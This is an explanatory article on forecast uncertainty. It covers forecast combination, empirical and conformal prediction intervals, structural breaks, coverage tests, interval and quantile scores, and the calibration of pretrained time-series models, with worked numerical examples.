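Simple averages of forecasts often beat elaborate weighting schemes that should be superior in theory. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, calls this the "forecast combination puzzle". A common explanation is that the weights are themselves estimates, so they add parameter error. Kolassa found that neither simple nor weighted combinations were consistently better.

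Qu, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Prediction Intervals for Model Averaging*, found that estimated weights gave more accurate forecasts than equal weights for 414 house prices in Taipei, where larger models were clearly better. Equal weights did better in forecasts of the equity premium, the extra return on shares over safe assets, that combined 20 models with one predictor each. This suggests using equal weights unless the data clearly favour some of the models.

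### When no model in the set is right

Bayesian averaging treats each model's weight as the probability that it is true, which makes sense only if one of the models is true. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) distinguishes this "M-closed" case from the "M-open" case, in which every candidate may be wrong. In the M-open case, the weight can settle on the model closest to the truth even if that model is wrong.

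Suppose two wrong models start with equal weights, but one typically gives each new observation a probability 5% higher than the other does. After 100 observations, the odds in its favour are 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 130 to 1. If the gap between the models' forecasts has not changed, the variance between them has fallen by 97%. The forecaster has learned only which of the two wrong models is better, even though the uncertainty about the model seems to be resolved.

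*Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) warns that when none of the candidate models is correct, Bayesian averaging can behave more like selecting one model than combining several. It proposes stacking instead, which chooses the weights that make the combined forecast most accurate on observations left out of the fitting. A model that is worse overall can keep a substantial weight if it does well where the others do badly.

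Qu and colleagues' method adds a possible future value to the data and re-estimates all the models and weights. It rejects the value if the combined forecast misses it by an unusually large amount compared with the errors on the other observations. The values that remain form the interval. The method does not require any model to be right, because the errors it compares already include the effects of a wrong model.

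In simulations with 150 observations and 16 deliberately wrong models, coverage was close to the nominal level. In simulated time series, coverage was close to nominal with 100 observations and closer with 200. For time series, the guarantee holds only in large samples and only if the process is stationary, so it does not apply if the future behaves differently from the past.

Adding more models cannot remove the problem altogether. Draper considers ten yes-or-no observations. A complete model of them assigns a probability to each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences, and every further observation doubles that number. The number of possible models always grows faster than the data, so the forecaster has to exclude most of them in advance. Excluding a model gives it zero probability, which no evidence can raise. Draper therefore recommends looking for plausible alternatives whose forecasts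 differ substantially from the favoured model's.

A forecaster could also reserve some probability for whatever the listed models omit. Draper sees no general answer to how large that probability should be or where to put it. In the drift example, suppose the forecaster gives 10% to an unnamed model with the same variance of 1,600 but a mean 100 away from 220. The total variance rises from 1,600 to 2,500. If the mean were 50 away, the total would be 1,825, and if it were 200 away, 5,200. The interval therefore depends largely on a number that the forecaster has invented. Draper quotes the statistician George Barnard's advice that people must eventually decide as if they had covered all the possibilities, while staying alert to later evidence that they had not.

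## Building intervals from past forecast errors, and what change does to them

Instead of estimating random, parameter and model error one by one, a forecaster can measure their total. The forecaster goes back to earlier dates, forecasts from each of them as if the later data did not exist, and records how far the forecasts missed. W. W. Williams and M. L. Goodman described this approach in 1971, but it was so tedious that Gardner (1988) knew of no later application. Cheap computing has since removed that obstacle. Lee and Scholtes (2013), in *Empirical Prediction Intervals Revisited*, set out a procedure that might go as follows for a monthly series:

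1. Fit the method to the first 60 months and forecast each of the next 12.
2. Subtract each forecast from the outcome, which gives one out-of-sample error for each horizon.
3. Move the 60-month window forward by one month, refit the method and forecast again. Continue to the end of the record.
4. For each horizon, sort the errors and find the quantiles that match the nominal level. An 80% interval needs the 10% and 90% quantiles.
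5. Add these quantiles to today's point forecast.

Suppose a forecaster of monthly sales collects 19 errors from past one-month-ahead forecasts. From lowest to highest, they are −14, −9, −6, −4, −2, 0, 1, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 10, 11, 13, 16, 19, 24 and 37. For an 80% interval, the forecaster takes the second lowest and second highest, −9 and 24. With a point forecast of 100, the interval is 91 to 124. Its centre is above 100 because the method has usually forecast too low, with an average error of 6.5. A forecaster willing to assume that the errors are normally distributed can instead use their average and standard deviation, which gives 106.5 ± 1.28 × 11.8, or 91 to 122.

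Such errors reflect all three sources of uncertainty because each forecast was made before the shocks occurred, using parameters estimated from a limited window of data and a model that might have had the wrong form. Suppose a series varies around a fixed mean with a standard deviation of 10, and a flawed model's forecasts are 3 too high on average and vary with a standard deviation of 4. The forecast errors will average −3, with a standard deviation of √(100 + 16), or 10.8. The forecaster can allow for this bias and spread without knowing their causes.

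Lee and Scholtes prove that, with enough data, these intervals have the right coverage on average whatever model produced the forecasts. The proof requires a stationary process, so a forecaster should first remove any trend or seasonal pattern, for example by working with changes instead of levels. However, the width of the intervals does not respond to current conditions.

### Long horizons leave few errors

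The drift example has 26 yearly observations. If the forecaster estimates the drift from a window of ten changes, the record yields 15 errors for forecasts one year ahead but only six for forecasts ten years ahead. Those six overlap heavily because together they cover just 15 years, so one very bad year in the middle would affect all six.

Errors from the short window also overstate the uncertainty of a forecast that uses the full record, by about a fifth. By the drift formula, the error of a ten-year forecast has a standard deviation of 44.7 when the forecast is based on ten changes and 37.4 when it is based on all 25. A longer window would reduce the mismatch but leave even fewer errors.

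Intervals with higher nominal levels also need more past errors. The range from the smallest to the largest of 19 errors gives only a 90% interval, and a 95% interval needs at least 39 errors. In simulations and a study of exchange rates, Lee and Scholtes found the method fairly robust up to ten steps ahead with samples of more than 120 observations. Ten years of monthly data contain 120 observations, but few annual series are that long.

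One remedy is to pool errors from neighbouring horizons. Krüger and Plett (2024), in *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts*, studied 1,307 forecasts of German economic growth made up to two years before the end of the target year. The forecasts had 525 different horizons, with only about 2.5 errors for each, so they fitted curves to all the errors, assuming that uncertainty rises with the horizon and eventually levels off. For a forecaster writing in mid-September, Krüger and Plett suggest an 80% interval of about ±0.35 percentage points for growth in the current year and ±2 points for the next.

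In cross-validated tests, the intervals' coverage was close to the nominal level. But the effective sample is smaller than the number of forecasts, because errors in forecasts for the same year tend to be correlated, and the data cover only about 32 years.

### Forecasts made by judgement

Past errors are especially useful when nobody can write down the model behind a forecast. Krüger and Plett studied forecasts from many institutions, each with its own procedures, and needed only the forecasts and the outcomes.

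*Estimates of Uncertainty around the RBA's Forecasts* (2012), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, explains that no single model is a good guide to the bank's forecast, in which judgement plays a large role. A model can overstate the bank's uncertainty because it leaves out things the staff know, such as the planned introduction of a sales tax. It can also understate the uncertainty, because an economist who builds a model today knows that unemployment trended downward over the sample, which forecasters at the time did not know. In the paper's comparison, ranges from a model broadly agreed with ranges from past errors, but they were narrower for unemployment and growth and wider for consumer prices.

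The paper also describes how two other central banks allow for current conditions when they use past errors. The Bank of England calculates the average size of its past errors and then adjusts that average by judgement. The US Federal Reserve publishes its average errors over the previous twenty years and states in words whether uncertainty is now higher or lower than usual.

### Ranges that experts state themselves

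A simpler alternative is to ask experts for a range. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, in *Managerial Miscalibration*, analysed more than 13,300 forecasts of the next year's return on the S&P 500 index of US shares. Most came from chief financial officers, who answered quarterly surveys between 2001 and 2011. Respondents gave one return that they thought the market had a 1-in-10 chance of falling below and another that it had a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding, which together form an 80% interval.

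The intervals contained the actual return only 36.3% of the time. They were 14.5 percentage points wide on average, but the middle 80% of actual returns spanned 42.2 points.

A follow-up, *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020), found that only 24.0% of executives' intervals contained the actual return in surveys after mid-2011. Over the whole period, their point forecasts averaged about 5%, the same as actual returns, so bias in those forecasts does not explain the low coverage. Executives learned from misses, but too slowly. After a miss, they widened their next interval by an average of only 2 percentage points, and by the ninth miss they no longer widened it.

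The coverage figures are less certain than the thousands of forecasts behind them suggest, because everyone in a given survey was forecasting the same return. For example, all 280 respondents in the first survey of 2008 missed the crash that followed. The comparison of widths is stronger evidence. The middle 80% of returns going back to 1950 spans 40.6 points, and only 3.5% of the executives' intervals were that wide.

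Professional economists have a similar problem, though not at every horizon. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) reports a study of 16,559 forecasts from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which the forecasters were 53% confident on average and right 23% of the time. In Liberty Street Economics' *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), Marco Del Negro of the New York Fed compares forecasters' squared errors in the same survey with the variances implied by their stated probabilities. One to two years ahead, the squared errors were two to four times those variances. With normal errors, an 80% interval would then contain 48% to 64% of outcomes. Less than a year ahead, forecasters were if anything too cautious. The long-horizon result is clearer for output growth than for inflation, where the estimates are too imprecise to rule out good calibration.

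In *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, Soll, Palley and colleagues suggest that one explanation for overconfidence is that people know their picture of the possible outcomes could be wrong but do not know how to include that in their stated probabilities. An executive might thus allow for the market's ups and downs but not for the chance of being wrong about how large they usually are.

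### A safety factor from past overconfidence

A user who receives a range that is probably too narrow can multiply its width. In *Statistics of Past Errors as a Source of Safety Factors*, Shlyakhter estimated the multiplier needed by comparing old estimates with later, more accurate values. The data included measurements in nuclear physics, United Nations population projections made in 1972 for 1985, and US energy projections for 1990. In every dataset, errors of several reported standard deviations were far more common than a normal distribution implies.

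Shlyakhter explains this with a model in which the true standard deviation exceeds the reported one by a factor that varies from case to case. For physical measurements, the fitted model implies that a 95% range should extend about 3.8 reported standard deviations on either side of the estimate, instead of the usual 1.96. For population and energy projections, it should extend about 8.

Even these factors were calculated without the worst errors. Shlyakhter excluded 31 of 164 countries because of extreme errors, caused for instance by unexpected migration, and about a quarter of the energy sectors because their errors exceeded 100 standard deviations. The results also depend on treating the projections' "low" and "high" variants as a 68% range, although their publishers had stated no probability. Because a standard factor widens the intervals of careful and careless studies alike, Shlyakhter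 recommends applying it openly, after the ordinary calculation, so that a reader can remove it.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past errors to build intervals with guaranteed coverage. In the sales example, the next error can fall in any of 20 positions relative to the 19 past errors: below the smallest, above the largest, or in one of the 18 gaps between them. If every position is equally likely, the next error has a 16-in-20 chance of falling between the second smallest and the second largest. The interval from 91 to 124 then has exactly 80% coverage, even with so few errors and no assumption about their distribution. This coverage holds however bad the forecasting method is, though a bad method will produce wide intervals.

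The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the past errors and the next one is equally likely. Errors in a time series often violate this. If a firm's sales are growing and its forecast errors grow with them, the next error is more likely than any past error to be the largest. Exchangeability also fails when errors are small in some periods and large in others, even if the process is stationary.

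Adaptive versions change the interval as outcomes arrive. One of them, quantile tracking, is simple enough that a forecaster can do it by hand. For an 80% interval, the forecaster widens each side by 0.8 of a fixed step after a miss and narrows it by 0.2 of a step after a hit. Four hits undo the widening from one miss, so the width can settle only when about one outcome in five falls outside the interval. Another version, adaptive conformal inference, applies the same kind of rule to the nominal level used to calculate the interval.

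These rules can be slow to catch up. Suppose the standard deviation of the errors triples from 10 to 30, so the right interval widens from ±12.8 to ±38.4. With a step of 0.4, which is 5% of the earlier average absolute error, each miss widens the interval by 0.32 on each side. Even if every outcome missed, the interval would take 80 forecasts to reach the right width. The rule also makes the same adjustment whether the outcome is 1 unit outside the interval or 100.

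Cho and Matteson (2026), in *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals*, propose using the size of the errors as well. They divide each error by the spread that the forecasting model had stated, then fit a GARCH model to the results. The forecast variance of the next scaled error might be, for example,

0.1 + 0.2 × (last scaled error)² + 0.7 × (previous variance)

In normal times this variance is 1. After an error three times the stated spread, it rises to 2.6, which makes the next interval 61% wider.

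They tested the methods on three time-series foundation models, Chronos, Moirai and TimesFM, using data on bike rentals, electricity demand, air pollution and the flow of the Colorado River. These models can forecast a new series without retraining, but Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* that users often still need to adapt them, for instance by calibrating their uncertainty. The table shows the results for Moirai's 80% intervals for the river's flow, 9 to 16 steps ahead. The last column gives how far coverage typically strayed from 80% within runs of 100 forecasts.

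| Intervals | Average coverage | Median width (cubic feet per second) | Typical deviation from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai's own | 68% | 1,723 | 20 points |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 80% | 3,089 | 24 points |
| Quantile tracking | 80% | 4,669 | 22 points |
| Volatility correction | 80% | 2,033 | 10 points |

Both conformal methods achieved the right average coverage, but their intervals were much wider than the model's own and their coverage was less steady. This was a difficult case, but the conformal methods also made coverage over short periods less steady in almost every other combination of model, series and horizon. The volatility correction did best in nearly all of them. Its deviations one to four steps ahead were 4.5 to 6.4 points, close to the 4 points that chance alone would produce if misses were independent.

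The comparison comes from the designers of the winning method, and its advantage shrank at longer horizons and for 95% intervals.

### A change that is not in the record

All these methods estimate uncertainty from past errors. In November 2007, the Federal Reserve's policy committee projected unemployment of 4.8% for the end of 2010, and the typical error over the previous twenty years was 1.1 percentage points. Unemployment was actually 9.6%. *Estimates of Uncertainty around the RBA's Forecasts* calculates that, if errors were normally distributed with constant variance, a miss that large should happen once in 80,000 forecasts. More plausibly, either the variance had changed or large errors were always more common than the normal distribution implies.

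The economic forecasts for 2020 are a clearer case. A forecaster at the end of 2019 could have used every error since the 1980s, including those from the financial crisis, and found none caused by governments closing much of the economy to stop a disease, so no interval based on the quantiles of those errors could have allowed for it.

Liberty Street Economics reports that professional forecasters' average stated uncertainty about the next year's output growth doubled in 2020, once the pandemic had arrived. Their uncertainty about inflation did not rise dramatically between 2020 and 2022, even though most sharply raised their inflation forecasts and their inflation errors also became much larger. They had widened their ranges mainly for output growth, which the pandemic had already hit.

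A huge error causes the opposite problem once it enters the record. Suppose a forecaster has 19 errors with a typical size of 1 and then makes an error of 10. The root mean squared error rises from 1 to 2.4, so an interval based on it will be more than twice as wide until the large error drops out of the window. The 10% and 90% quantiles would barely move. An interval based on the quantiles is more useful if the shock was a one-off, but it reflects little of the evidence that such shocks occur.

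### Why shifts in the average do the most damage

Clements and Hendry developed the best-known account of which changes make forecasts fail. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, use the term "forecast failure" for forecasts that are significantly worse than the model's past accuracy would suggest. They argue that the main cause is a location shift, a change in the average level around which the series varies, and that an incorrect model rarely causes forecast failure by itself.

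To see why, suppose a shop's daily ice-cream sales equal 100, plus 2 for each degree the temperature is above its average of 15, plus noise with a standard deviation of 5. The temperature has a standard deviation of 4, and the forecaster knows each day's temperature in advance.

| Situation | Average error | Standard deviation of error |
|---|---|---|
| The model is right | 0 | 5 |
| The model leaves out temperature | 0 | 9.4 |
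| The effect of a degree rises from 2 to 3 | 0 | 6.4 |
| Average sales fall from 100 to 70 | −30 | 5 |

Leaving out temperature nearly doubles the typical error, but it did so in the past too, so an interval built from past errors already allows for it. A change in the effect of temperature makes the errors somewhat larger, but the errors on warm and cold days still cancel out. When average sales fall, every forecast is about 30 too high until the forecaster changes the model, even if the model was exactly right before the shift.

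Many economic models make matters worse by always forecasting a return to the old average. In the earlier autoregression, 80% of any distance from the mean carries over to the next period. If the mean drops from 100 to 70 and the series settles around 70, the model keeps forecasting a recovery, to 76 in the next period and to about 97 in ten periods.

Breaks may matter less for average accuracy than this suggests. *Do structural breaks matter when forecasting?* (2017) introduces a test for this question, developed with Tom Boot. It cites a 1996 study by James Stock and Mark Watson, who found breaks in many US economic series but also found that modelling them did little to reduce the mean squared error. The two views are compatible because a forecaster has few data from after a recent break, so modelling it adds parameter error, and no model of past breaks gives the date of the next one.

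### Insurance against shifts

Castle and colleagues compare protection against location shifts to insurance, because it makes forecasts less accurate in ordinary times but more accurate after a break. One way to get this protection is to use forecasts that depend less on an estimated long-run average. The simplest such forecast is no change from the latest value.

In the autoregression, if the shocks have a standard deviation of 10 and the mean never changes, the no-change forecast's typical error is 5% larger than the correct model's one period ahead and 34% larger ten periods ahead. After the mean has dropped by 30 and the series has settled, the old model's typical ten-period error is 31.5, compared with 22.3 for the no-change forecast. Whether this protection against shifts is worth the lower accuracy when the mean is stable depends on how often shifts happen and how large they are.

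Forecasters can also add their latest error to the next forecast, which economists call an intercept correction. Exponential smoothing does something similar automatically. Averaging forecasts from several models may help too, if a shift affects them differently. Any of these methods can make forecasts worse when a shock is temporary. In many countries, output collapsed in the spring of 2020 and recovered much of the loss that summer. A no-change forecast made at the low point would have missed the recovery, whereas a model that returns to its old average would at least have predicted the right direction.

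In the British inflation of 2021 to 2023, by contrast, the first large errors came at the start of a lasting rise. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026), in *A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors*, argue that two successive misses in the same direction, the second larger than the first, probably mean that the trend has changed. The forecaster should then test whether a new trend explains both misses. In simulations with 80 past observations, a test at the 1% level detected trend changes of at least four times the standard deviation of the noise more than 90% of the time after one new observation. Detecting changes of at least twice the standard deviation took two observations.

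The method detected several changes of trend in monthly British prices, each after one or two large errors. One set of forecasts stayed reasonably accurate for 16 months, through the peak in inflation and the slowdown after it. The researchers developed the method knowing how the episode had ended, so a forecaster working at the time might have done less well. In *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?* (2026), the same three economists conclude that unpredictable shocks explain some of the bank's errors but slow reactions also contributed.

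### Widening an interval on purpose

These corrections begin only after a shift has caused at least one bad forecast. To allow for a shift beforehand, the forecaster has to widen the interval by judgement, and can easily overestimate the protection this gives.

Suppose the forecaster in the drift example adds a 5% chance of a sudden shift next year, up or down, with a standard deviation of 40. The 95% interval widens only from ±20 to about ±23.5, and more than half of such shifts would still fall outside it. The interval is still correct, because a 95% interval may miss one year in twenty, and years with a shift account for more than half of the misses. The 99% interval doubles from about ±27 to ±53.

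Nearly all of that extra width comes from assumed numbers, as with the probability reserved for unlisted models. A planner who could not survive a fall of 50 should therefore examine it as a scenario, even though it lies far outside the 95% interval.

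## Checking intervals and comparing methods

The only way to test an interval's stated probability is to compare the interval with outcomes that were not used to build it. Over many dates or series, 95% intervals should contain the outcome about 95% of the time.

How close the observed coverage should be to the nominal level depends on the number of forecasts. If the true coverage equals the nominal level p and misses are independent, the observed coverage over n forecasts has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For 95% intervals, that is 4.9 percentage points with 20 forecasts, 2.2 with 100 and 0.7 with 1,000.

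A user can learn little about coverage from 20 forecasts. Correct 95% intervals miss three or more times in 20 only about 8% of the time, so a user might accept two misses and become suspicious at three. But intervals that contain only 85% of outcomes would still pass this test 40% of the time. The user needs nearly 200 independent forecasts to have an 80% chance of telling 90% coverage from 95%. A firm that forecasts 1,000 products for the same month does not have 1,000 independent tests, because one recession could push most of the outcomes below their intervals.

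Errors at different horizons can also offset each other in the average. If 80% intervals contain 95% of outcomes one month ahead and 65% twelve months ahead, average coverage across the two horizons is 80%, although the first set is too wide and the second too narrow. The forecaster should therefore calculate coverage separately for each horizon. Counting the misses above and below the interval separately also helps. A shop that holds enough stock to meet demand at the top of an 80% interval expects to run out one month in ten, but if all the misses are above the interval, it will run out one month in five.

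### Misses that come in runs

In 1998 the econometrician Peter Christoffersen proposed a test for intervals that miss at the right overall rate but whose misses tend to cluster. If an interval makes full use of what the forecaster knows, a miss today should not make a miss tomorrow more likely. The test compares the miss rate after a miss with the miss rate after a hit.

Suppose a forecaster issues a 90% interval for each of 100 days and misses ten times, in five separate pairs of consecutive days. Coverage is exactly 90%, but five of the ten misses were followed by another miss (50%), compared with only five of the 89 hits that had a following day (6%). A likelihood-ratio test measures how much better two separate rates fit the record than a single rate does. Here the statistic is 12.4, far above the 5% threshold of 3.84, and independent misses would produce a value that large in only about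 one record in 2,000. Christoffersen also combined this statistic with one for overall coverage, so that a single test checks for both incorrect coverage and clustered misses.

Changing volatility is a common cause of such runs, because intervals of constant width miss mostly in turbulent periods.

The test compares each period only with the one before, so it could fail to detect misses that recur every Monday. It also works best for one-step forecasts. Ten-year forecasts made in successive years share nine of their ten annual shocks, so their misses will cluster even if the intervals are perfect.

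### Good coverage overall, poor coverage in rapid intensification

Intervals can have good overall coverage and still fail in the cases that matter most. In *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions*, Azizi, Tam and colleagues (2026) predicted 24-hour changes in the wind speeds of tropical cyclones. They averaged the predictions of five neural networks that used 13 measurements of each storm and its surroundings, and the text of the US National Hurricane Center's discussions of it. The test data were 1,150 forecasts for 66 storms in 2022 and 2023.

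To build 90% intervals, the researchers used the errors on some of these storms to set the widths for the rest, and repeated this with 100 random splits. They kept all the forecasts for a storm on the same side of each split because errors within a storm are related. The intervals contained 91.7% of outcomes on average, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points across splits. With about 460 independent forecasts in each test, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. The rest comes from the dependence within storms and from differences in the widths between splits.

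The intervals did worse in rapid intensification, which the researchers defined as a rise of at least 30 knots in 24 hours. For each of the seven methods they tried, the 90% intervals contained fewer than 90% of these outcomes. The test data included 97 such cases, or 8% of the total, too few to affect average coverage much. Even if half of them had fallen outside their intervals, overall coverage would still have been 91% if the intervals had contained 95% of the other cases.

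The intervals failed most strikingly for Hurricane Otis, which hit Acapulco in October 2023. For one 24-hour period, the interval was a rise of 9 to 40 knots, but the winds rose by 90. The intervals still contained 70% of the outcomes for Otis, because most of the misses came while it was strengthening fastest.

Some of this shortfall was unavoidable, because the researchers chose the cases by their outcomes. Even a perfect 90% interval misses more than 10% of unusually high outcomes. With normal errors, it contains only 68% of outcomes at least one standard deviation above the forecast. A fairer test would select cases using information available in advance, such as conditions that favour rapid strengthening. Azizi and colleagues suggest calibrating intervals for cases selected this way. The finding is still a useful warning for a coastal town, because good coverage of weak storms does not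 help the town prepare for a strong one.

Coverage was more consistent across horizons. In a separate analysis of forecasts from one to five days ahead, three methods for building the wind intervals gave average coverage between 89% and 92% at every horizon. To achieve this, the intervals had to be much wider at longer horizons, with median widths rising from about 40 knots at one day to between 100 and 126 knots at five days.

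### The interval score

Coverage is easy to manipulate. A forecaster who gives an infinitely wide interval 19 times and an absurdly narrow one the twentieth time will have 95% coverage. A useful measure must therefore also penalise width. The interval score does this:

score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome misses the interval

Here α is the intended probability that the outcome falls outside the interval, and lower scores are better. Each unit by which the outcome misses the interval adds 10 to the score for an 80% interval (α = 0.2), 20 for a 90% interval, and 40 for a 95% interval.

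Suppose forecaster A gives an 80% interval of 90 to 110 and forecaster B gives 80 to 120.

| Outcome | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
| 105 | 20 | 40 |
| 115 | 20 + 10 × 5 = 70 | 40 |

A's narrower interval improves its score when the outcome is 105 and worsens it when the outcome is 115. If these were the only possible outcomes, A would have the better average score as long as 115 occurred less than 40% of the time.

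The multiplier 2/α gives forecasters a reason to state their limits honestly. If A raises the upper limit by one unit, the width always increases by 1, but the penalty falls by 10 whenever the outcome is above the new limit. The change improves A's average score as long as more than one outcome in ten lies above the limit. The best upper limit is therefore the 90% quantile, and by the same reasoning the best lower limit is the 10% quantile. Statisticians call a score "proper" if forecasters can expect their best result by stating what they believe.

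A few large misses can dominate the average score. The interval for Otis was 31 knots wide and missed by 50, so at the 90% level it scores 31 + 20 × 50 = 1,031. The average score across all the forecasts was 57, so this one miss added as much to the total as 18 average forecasts. A comparison of two methods therefore needs many cases, and the forecaster should check whether the result depends on one or two of them.

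### Quantile loss

The quantile loss, also called the pinball loss, scores one quantile at a time. For a forecast q of the quantile at level τ and an outcome y, the loss is

- τ × (y − q) if the outcome is above q
- (1 − τ) × (q − y) if the outcome is below q

For the 90% quantile, the penalty is 0.9 for each unit the forecast is too low and 0.1 for each unit it is too high. A shop faces the same problem if it loses nine times as much from each unit of shortage as from each unit of surplus.

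The interval score is the sum of the quantile losses for the two limits, multiplied by 2/α. When the outcome is 115, A's lower limit of 90 has a loss of 0.1 × 25 = 2.5, and its upper limit of 110 has a loss of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The sum is 7, and multiplying it by 2/α = 10 gives 70, as in the table.

At the median, the quantile loss is half the absolute error, so it measures the accuracy of a point forecast. Averaging the loss over many quantile levels scores the whole distribution and approximates the widely used continuous ranked probability score.

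### Why these scores mix calibration with sharpness

An interval can score well because its probability is right or because it is narrow, and the total score does not show which. In the earlier example of the shop whose ice-cream sales depend on the temperature, a forecaster who ignores temperature has errors with a standard deviation of 9.4, while one who uses it has errors with a standard deviation of 5.

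| Forecaster | 80% interval | Coverage | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores temperature, states the right width | ±12.1 | 80% | 33 |
| Uses temperature, overconfident | ±4.5 | 63% | 19 |
| Uses temperature, states the right width | ±6.4 | 80% | 17.5 |

The overconfident forecaster scores much better than the perfectly calibrated one who ignores temperature. Correcting the overconfidence improves the score by only 8%, although it cuts the share of misses from 37% to about 20%.

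Real comparisons show the same effect. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested several methods on blood glucose readings taken every five minutes. ARIMA had the lowest quantile loss, just ahead of TiRex, a pretrained time-series foundation model. But ARIMA's quantiles were off by an average of 14 percentage points, compared with 3 for TiRex, so using quantile loss to judge calibration would have led to the wrong choice.

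It is still reasonable to choose between methods by their combined scores and then use coverage to decide whether the chosen method's intervals need correcting. A forecaster who always gives the long-run range of sales is perfectly calibrated but gives the same interval for hot and cold weeks. Forecasters can often use past errors to widen sharp but overconfident intervals, but they need better information to narrow intervals that are calibrated but vague.

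### Telling similar methods apart

Two methods can have equally accurate point forecasts and very different intervals. Adler and colleagues included a series of pure random noise, for which no method can do better than forecasting the average. ARIMA and five pretrained models were within 1% of each other on a standard measure of point accuracy. The pretrained models' intervals were close to the ideal width, but ARIMA's were about twice as wide.

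Sometimes coverage does not distinguish the methods either. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019), in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, compared two versions of their own method, the one they entered in the competition and a later revision. On the competition's combined measure of point accuracy, the versions scored 0.865 and 0.864. Each had overall coverage within one percentage point of its nominal level. But the revised version's interval score was 13.31, compared with 15.18 for the original.

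Part of this improvement arose because the original version aimed for 90% intervals, while the competition scored intervals at the 95% level. With normal errors, that mismatch alone would raise the score by about 6%, less than half of the actual difference of 14%. The researchers also developed the revision after the competition had ended, so it was not tested under the same conditions as the original.

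In the cyclone study, intervals from models with and without the forecasters' discussions had the same coverage, 91.7%. Adding the discussions reduced the median width from 41.9 knots to 39.5 and the average interval score from 62.3 to 57.3. The lower score shows that the narrower intervals did not lead to larger or more frequent misses. The average error of the point forecasts also fell, from 9.9 knots to 8.9. Azizi and colleagues resampled whole storms and found that the gain in point accuracy was unlikely to be due to chance, but they gave no resampled range for the difference in interval scores.

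### The record in forecasting competitions

The evidence that intervals are too narrow goes back to the early forecasting competitions. *Confidence intervals. An empirical investigation of the series in the M-competition* (1987) examined prediction intervals, which it called "confidence intervals", for the 1,001 series of the first M-competition. The share of observations outside the intervals was close to the nominal rate on the data used to fit the models, but much higher on new data for the great majority of series, horizons and methods. The paper therefore supplied tables for building more realistic intervals.

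On his blog, Hyndsight, Hyndman reports a similar result from a 2002 paper that he co-wrote. Nominal 95% intervals from exponential smoothing models contained only 71% to 87% of the outcomes in held-out data. If the errors were normal, their true standard deviation was 1.3 to 1.9 times as large as the models implied. Hyndman attributes the low coverage to the sources of error that such intervals leave out.

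The fourth competition, M4, was the first to include interval forecasts. It used 100,000 time series. Yearly, quarterly and monthly series made up 95% of these and required forecasts up to six years, eight quarters and 18 months ahead, respectively. Agathangelou, Trihinas and Katakis (2020), in *A Multi-Factor Analysis of Forecasting Methods*, count more than 50 valid entries, of which only 18 gave intervals for every series. The organisers ranked the intervals by a scaled interval score and also reported how far each method's coverage was from 95% (MOFC, *M4 competition*). The scaling divides each score by the typical past change in the series, so that series measured in millions do not dominate those measured in units.

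*The M4 Competition* (2018) reports that the two methods with the most accurate point forecasts also achieved "an amazing success" in specifying their 95% intervals. One combined statistical and machine-learning techniques in a single model, and the other averaged seven statistical methods and one machine-learning method.

Forecasters can avoid the usual undercoverage by widening their intervals, as Castle and colleagues did. For their revised intervals, they started from the standard formula for an autoregression, allowed for parameter error, and added an extra margin. They set the margin by withholding the last part of each series and checking which value gave good coverage and a low interval score. Without it, the intervals would have been too narrow, because although the residuals looked normal within two standard deviations of the mean, extreme ones were more common than a normal distribution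 implies.

M4 therefore shows that forecasters can achieve good average coverage when they can tune interval widths on thousands of similar series. It is weaker evidence about any particular forecast. Castle and colleagues note that their coverage figures average over all horizons, and that coverage varied, perhaps more than they had expected, when they moved the test period.

The next competition, M5, in 2020, used Walmart sales data. Entrants had to forecast nine quantiles of daily sales up to 28 days ahead and were scored with a scaled quantile loss. Adler and colleagues later used a version of these data, grouped into 70 series by store and department, to compare pretrained models with older methods. The pretrained models' quantiles were off by an average of 3 to 5 percentage points, compared with 11 for N-BEATS, a neural network trained on the series being forecast, and 13 for ARIMA.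 However, the training data for two of the five pretrained models included M5 data.

### Are pretrained models well calibrated?

Adler and colleagues tested the five pretrained models on six datasets. Their main measure, the probabilistic calibration error, averages the errors at the nine quantile levels from 10% to 90%. For example, if 14% of outcomes fall below a model's 10% quantiles, the error at that level is 4 percentage points. The table gives the results in percentage points.

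| Data | Five pretrained models | N-BEATS | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online reviews, hourly | 1.2–1.5 | 6.1 | 17.6 |
| Shop sales, daily (M5) | 3.1–5.2 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Blood glucose, every 5 minutes | 3.1–5.0 | 9.2 | 14.1 |
| Heart rate, every second | 4.8–7.7 | 12.1 | 20.4 |
| Reported crime, daily | 1.4–3.5 | 10.3 | 16.8 |
| US patents, monthly | 15.4–25.9 | 24.2 | 24.7 |
| Pure noise | 0.4–1.2 | 7.2 | 12.2 |

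Except on patents, where every method did badly, the pretrained models were better calibrated than both alternatives, and their intervals did not generally tend to be too wide or too narrow. Adler and colleagues suggest that this is because the models were trained to minimise the quantile loss, which directly rewards calibration.

The comparison with ARIMA is less convincing than it looks. An ARIMA model fitted to a long series of normal noise should estimate its spread almost exactly, so intervals twice the ideal width suggest a problem with how the researchers set up or calculated this baseline. Doubling the width would by itself produce a calibration error of about 11 points, close to the 12 they measured on noise. ARIMA's intervals were also too wide on the real series, whereas those from classical methods are usually too narrow. N-BEATS is the sounder comparison, and the pretrained models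 beat it clearly on five of the six datasets.

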